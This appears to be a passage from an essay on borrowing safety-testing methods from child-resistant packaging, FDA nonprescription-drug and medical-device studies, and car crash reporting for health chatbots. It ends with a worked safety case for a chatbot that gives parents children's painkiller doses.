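The company starts with 50 children. The package passes if no more than five open it during the full ten minutes and fails if 15 or more do. If the number falls in between, the company tests more children in groups of 50, up to a total of 200. The passing limit for the first 50 is 10%, stricter than the official 20%, because a small group gives weaker evidence. If a fifth of all children could open the package, five or fewer out of 50 would do so only about 5% of the time. With 200 children, the limit rises to 40 openings, exactly 20%, so a package that a fifth of all children could open would have a roughly even chance of passing.

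Adults also have to be able to open the package, because if they struggle with the cap they may leave it off, and it then won't protect children. The company gives the package to 100 people aged 50 to 70, with only the printed instructions a customer would get. At least 90% must open it within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. CPSC acknowledged in the Federal Register (1995) that it had little experience of how people used child-resistant packaging when it developed its earlier rules, because such packaging was not yet common. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the test with older adults for pesticides, it agreed that more people would buy and properly use these packages if they were easier to open.

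Accidental poisoning deaths among American children under five fell from 216 in 1972 to 17 in 2018, after the rules came in, according to Bragg (2025) in *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*. Packaging doesn't explain the whole fall, since medicine and parents' habits changed too. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, tried to isolate its effect by modelling death rates from 1964 to 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported the result as a 45% decrease in deaths from prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. Rodgers worked for CPSC, which had an interest in the result, but optimism alone probably wouldn't produce an effect that large.

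Deaths rose again to 90 in 2023. In Bragg's figures, 66 of these are under a code for narcotics and similar drugs. The code includes opioids such as fentanyl, and drugs bought on the street are not sold in tested bottles.

Adults can also undo the protection. In a study of calls to five poison centres, described in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Caregivers to blame for half of kids poisoned by prescription medications* (2020), more than half of the young children poisoned by prescription pills had swallowed them after an adult removed them from the safety packaging. The test doesn't cover this, because it begins with a closed bottle. Even a closed bottle mostly gives an adult time to step in, according to the review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*.

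AI companies could copy the packaging test's two-sided pass mark. A company that tests whether its age check keeps children out should also test whether adults can get in, and one that tests whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests should also test whether a nurse can still look up a dose. The packaging test excludes children and adults whose disability or illness would interfere with the task, and adults who can't read the consent form. AI companies shouldn't copy these exclusions, because chatbot users include all of these people.

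CPSC's approach to product changes is harder to apply to chatbots. The agency doesn't approve packages before sale, but its staff recommend retesting when the material, manufacturing process or contents change, and when complaints arrive. A chatbot's model can change several times a year, so following this advice would mean retesting it more often than a bottle cap, which may stay the same for years.

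### Medicines without a doctor

People who buy a medicine without a prescription have no doctor to explain it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may therefore ask the manufacturer to study whether people understand the label, whether they can tell if the medicine suits them, and how they use it at home.

For the first of these, FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends setting a target for each important message in advance, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The company then calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates that fit the data. The message passes only if the bottom of that range is above the target. This is slightly stricter than the formula above, because the interval leaves out 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at the bottom. If all 20 testers succeeded, the test would show a success rate of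 at least 83% instead of at least 86%.

The participants should include people who read poorly, in proportion to their share of the population. The company has to measure reading ability with a test, because years of schooling are not a reliable guide to it. It should also ask participants to use the label, for example to work out how many teaspoons to give an eight-year-old who weighs 52 pounds.

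Deciding whether to take the medicine is a separate task. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) gives the example of a drug that diabetics must avoid. If 1,000 people take part, 50 of them diabetic, and everyone decides to take the drug, then 95% of participants choose correctly but none of the diabetics do. The FDA lets the company propose which success rate to use, but expects the company to decide before the study starts. A chatbot company should also choose in advance, because a high overall success rate could hide the failure of everyone who needed to be told "no".

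Users can also score high on single steps even when some of them get the whole task wrong. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a test of 710 consumers' understanding of a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. About 98% understood that they should give the first dose, and 90% understood that they should call emergency services immediately. Only 81% got the whole sequence right, from checking the person to calling for help.

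People can understand a label without following it, as the FDA's guidance makes clear. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports that comprehension of single statements is often above 90%, but people's choices and behaviour can be worse. Actual-use studies are meant to measure that behaviour, but they are much messier than comprehension tests.

Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill that Americans can buy without a prescription, is a good example. Its manufacturer ran a 24-week study, according to Healio's *FDA advisers unanimously support approval of over-the-counter birth control pill* (2023). The FDA's slides for the advisers, *NDA 017031 S-041 / Opill (norgestrel) tablet, 0.075 mg* (2023), list serious problems: half of the participants stopped taking part, and the manufacturer counted six pregnancies while the FDA counted nine. In discussion questions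 for the advisers' meeting, the FDA added that about a third of participants had "improbable dosing", such as saying they had taken more pills than the researchers had given them.

The advisers still voted unanimously for the pill, and the FDA approved it that July, partly because other contraceptives sold without a prescription carry a higher risk of unintended pregnancy. This seems a sensible way to treat an imperfect study, but Opill also had decades of evidence behind it, which no new chatbot has.

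Chatbot companies could adopt this sequence of studies almost unchanged. Many of the experiments on disclaimers measured only what people understood or intended, so they go no further than the FDA's label studies. Companies also have logs of what users asked, so they needn't rely on users' memories, but the logs don't show what medicine they took. Chatbot answers also vary from user to user, whereas every buyer of a medicine gets the same label.

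### Fifteen users and a medical device

Makers of medical devices test with far fewer people. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA asks them to list the critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as setting the dose on an insulin pump. At least 15 people from each group of users then try these tasks with the finished device in realistic conditions. Nurses and patients count as separate groups, and the company's employees shouldn't take part.

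The guidance sets no pass rate. If all 15 testers succeeded, the result would show only that at least 82% of users can succeed, which is too low for an insulin pump. The test is meant to find design faults. A fault that affects one user in five has about a 96% chance of appearing among the 15 testers, but one that affects one user in 100 has only a 14% chance. When a fault appears, the company has to ask the tester what went wrong and decide whether to change the design.

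This kind of test suits AI products well at an early stage because it is cheap enough to repeat after every important change, and an interview can reveal that a parent mistook millilitres for milligrams, which a success rate would not. Listing the critical tasks is much harder for a chatbot than for an insulin pump, which has perhaps a dozen, because users can always ask a chatbot something new. A company could start by sorting a large sample of real conversations by how much harm a mistake would do, and test the most dangerous groups first.

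All three regimes also assume that the maker controls the product. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. A small firm that tested its health app in March may be running a different model in April. The firm should keep using the version it tested, if the supplier allows this, and apply its safety case only to that version.

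### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use benchmarks or have a second LLM play the user. Bean and colleagues found that neither predicted how real people would do in the Oxford trial, and that the simulated users' results didn't vary the way people's did.

Benchmark questions already contain the relevant facts, but real users have to work out which facts to mention. An LLM told to play a patient is also unrealistic, because it usually writes clear messages, answers every question and reads the whole reply. It doesn't abandon the conversation when interrupted, and its medical knowledge probably leads it to mention that a headache came on suddenly. Running the simulation 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of how well the chatbot works for this kind of patient, but that estimate may not apply to real patients.

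In 2025, Tarek Naous and colleagues built a more realistic simulated user by training a model on the users' side of real conversations. GPT-4o succeeded in helping this simulated user with maths and coding problems about 57% of the time, compared with 75% when GPT-4o also played the user. The lower figure may not be accurate for real people, but the gap shows how much testing with a polite, articulate simulator can overstate how well a product works.

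A developer could check a user simulator by running it and a few hundred people through the same tasks. If the simulator fails on the same tasks as the people, the developer can use it to help choose what to test next, for example by picking the 50 worst out of 10,000 situations. The developer would have to repeat the check when the chatbot changes. A failure with a simulated user is a good reason to fix something, but a success is only weak evidence that people will manage.

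### Testing people who are used to the product

A one-hour test mostly measures beginners, who tend to be careful. In the month-long driving studies, people looked away more as they got used to the system. A company that tests a chatbot only on users' first day may therefore overestimate how often they will catch its mistakes later.

The company could plant errors in the first, fourth and twelfth weeks to find out how far the rate falls. It should use different people each time, since somebody who has discovered a planted error will be on guard for the next one. At 250 people per measurement, this takes 750 people for each kind of error. The errors must be harmless, which rules out telling a parent the wrong dose for a sick child. The company could use imaginary patients instead and correct each error as soon as the person has responded.

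People drop out of long studies, as they did in the Opill study. If half the participants drop out and 90% of the rest succeed, the success rate for everyone who started could be anywhere from 45%, if all the dropouts would have failed, to 95%, if they would all have succeeded. People who find a product confusing are probably more likely to leave, so the company shouldn't report the 90% alone.

A model may also be replaced before a 24-week study of it ends. A company with an established product can partly avoid this problem by recruiting people who have already used the product for months. Their habits are already formed, so the company can test a new model on experienced users within a week. This sample leaves out everybody who gave up on the product and can't show how people will adapt to the new model's quirks, but it is still much better than testing only newcomers.

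### Crashes that the maker doesn't hear about

No test before release can rule out rare harms, so the company has to keep looking for them afterwards. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that designers should document their assumptions about how people interact with a system and monitor those assumptions throughout the system's life. To do this, they need to find out when something has gone wrong, and carmakers often don't find out.

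Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when federal investigators asked about it. According to the NTSB, the Philadelphia car automatically called emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't show whether BlueCruise was on. The police couldn't have found out without Ford's help.

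Carmakers in the United States must report serious crashes if partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's systems may well crash more often or be used for more driving, but Tesla also learned of 83% of its incidents from data that its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford's data programmes weren't designed to detect such crashes. A company that detects more of its crashes can therefore appear to have more dangerous cars. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of these crashes. In April, the NTSB (2026) asked the road safety regulator to require new cars with partial automation to notify their maker of every reportable crash.

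Harm from chatbots is harder to detect, because no sensor registers it. If a man takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice, the hospital will record an overdose, and the doctor may never ask where he got the number. The company sees a short conversation that ended normally, which it can't distinguish from one that ended because the user was satisfied.

A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety. If one injured person in 100 reports what happened, about 300 people could be injured without the company receiving a report, by the same arithmetic as for a test with no failures.

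Companies could look for the missing cases by asking a random sample of users the next day what they did with the advice, though people who are badly hurt are the least likely to reply. Poison centres already ask callers what happened, and the study of prescription pills used such calls to find out who had removed the packaging. Researchers could do a similar study to find out whether anyone had consulted a chatbot. Regulators would also have to correct for how hard each company looks for cases, or companies that avoid finding them will seem safer than those that try to.

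### A safety case for a health chatbot

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give parents doses of common painkillers for children. Its top claim is that when untrained adults use the chatbot at home, fewer than one in 1,000 conversations about a dose leads to a dangerous dose, and at least 95% of people who describe an overdose seek emergency help. Pharmacists have defined a dangerous dose in advance. The targets are invented, but the company could test all of them:

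| What the sub-claim rests on | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It picks the wrong medicine or the wrong row of the dose table, with a dangerous result, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | 30,000 conversations based on real parents' questions, with no dangerous result |
| The interface | It never displays a dose until the parent has entered the child's age and weight and the name on the bottle, and it takes every dose from a verified table | Software tests of every entry in the table and every route to a dose |
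| The user | Fewer than 9 in 10,000 parents make a dangerous mistake when they enter these facts or measure the dose | About 3,330 parents measure a harmless liquid, with no dangerous mistake |
| The user | At least 95% of people who describe an overdose seek emergency help | 400 people act out the situation, and no more than 12 fail to seek help |

The limits in the first and third rows add up to the one in 1,000 in the top claim. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company's confidence in the total is about 90% rather than 95%. The argument does not rely on users to catch the model's errors. The parents in the test must include poor readers and people who have used the chatbot for months, and some of the parents should take the test late in the evening.

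The company may well fail, because among 3,330 tired parents, somebody will probably confuse a teaspoon with a tablespoon. The company would then have to improve the interface, perhaps by showing a picture of the right syringe, or make a weaker claim. The emergency target is also ambitious, since people in the Oxford trial chose the right level of care less than half the time.

A rate of one in 1,000 would also be too high for a large release, because a million dose conversations a week could then produce up to 1,000 dangerous doses. The company should start with perhaps 10,000 conversations a week, which could produce up to ten dangerous doses at that rate, and compare the results with those of parents who use only the leaflet in the box. It should expand only when follow-up supports a lower rate. After each model update, it has to rerun the 30,000 conversations and, if the update changes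 what parents see, repeat the tests with them.

The company should also announce in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. If the true rate is one in 1,000, then 10,000 follow-up interviews should uncover about ten dangerous doses, and there is less than a 5% chance of finding 16 or more. Finding 16 would therefore be enough to withdraw the claim. But the company shouldn't wait for 16 children to be given dangerous doses when the cause is plain. The interface is supposed to make a dose from outside the verified table impossible, so one such dose disproves that sub-claim. The chatbot should then stop giving doses and show the official leaflet until the company has found the fault.
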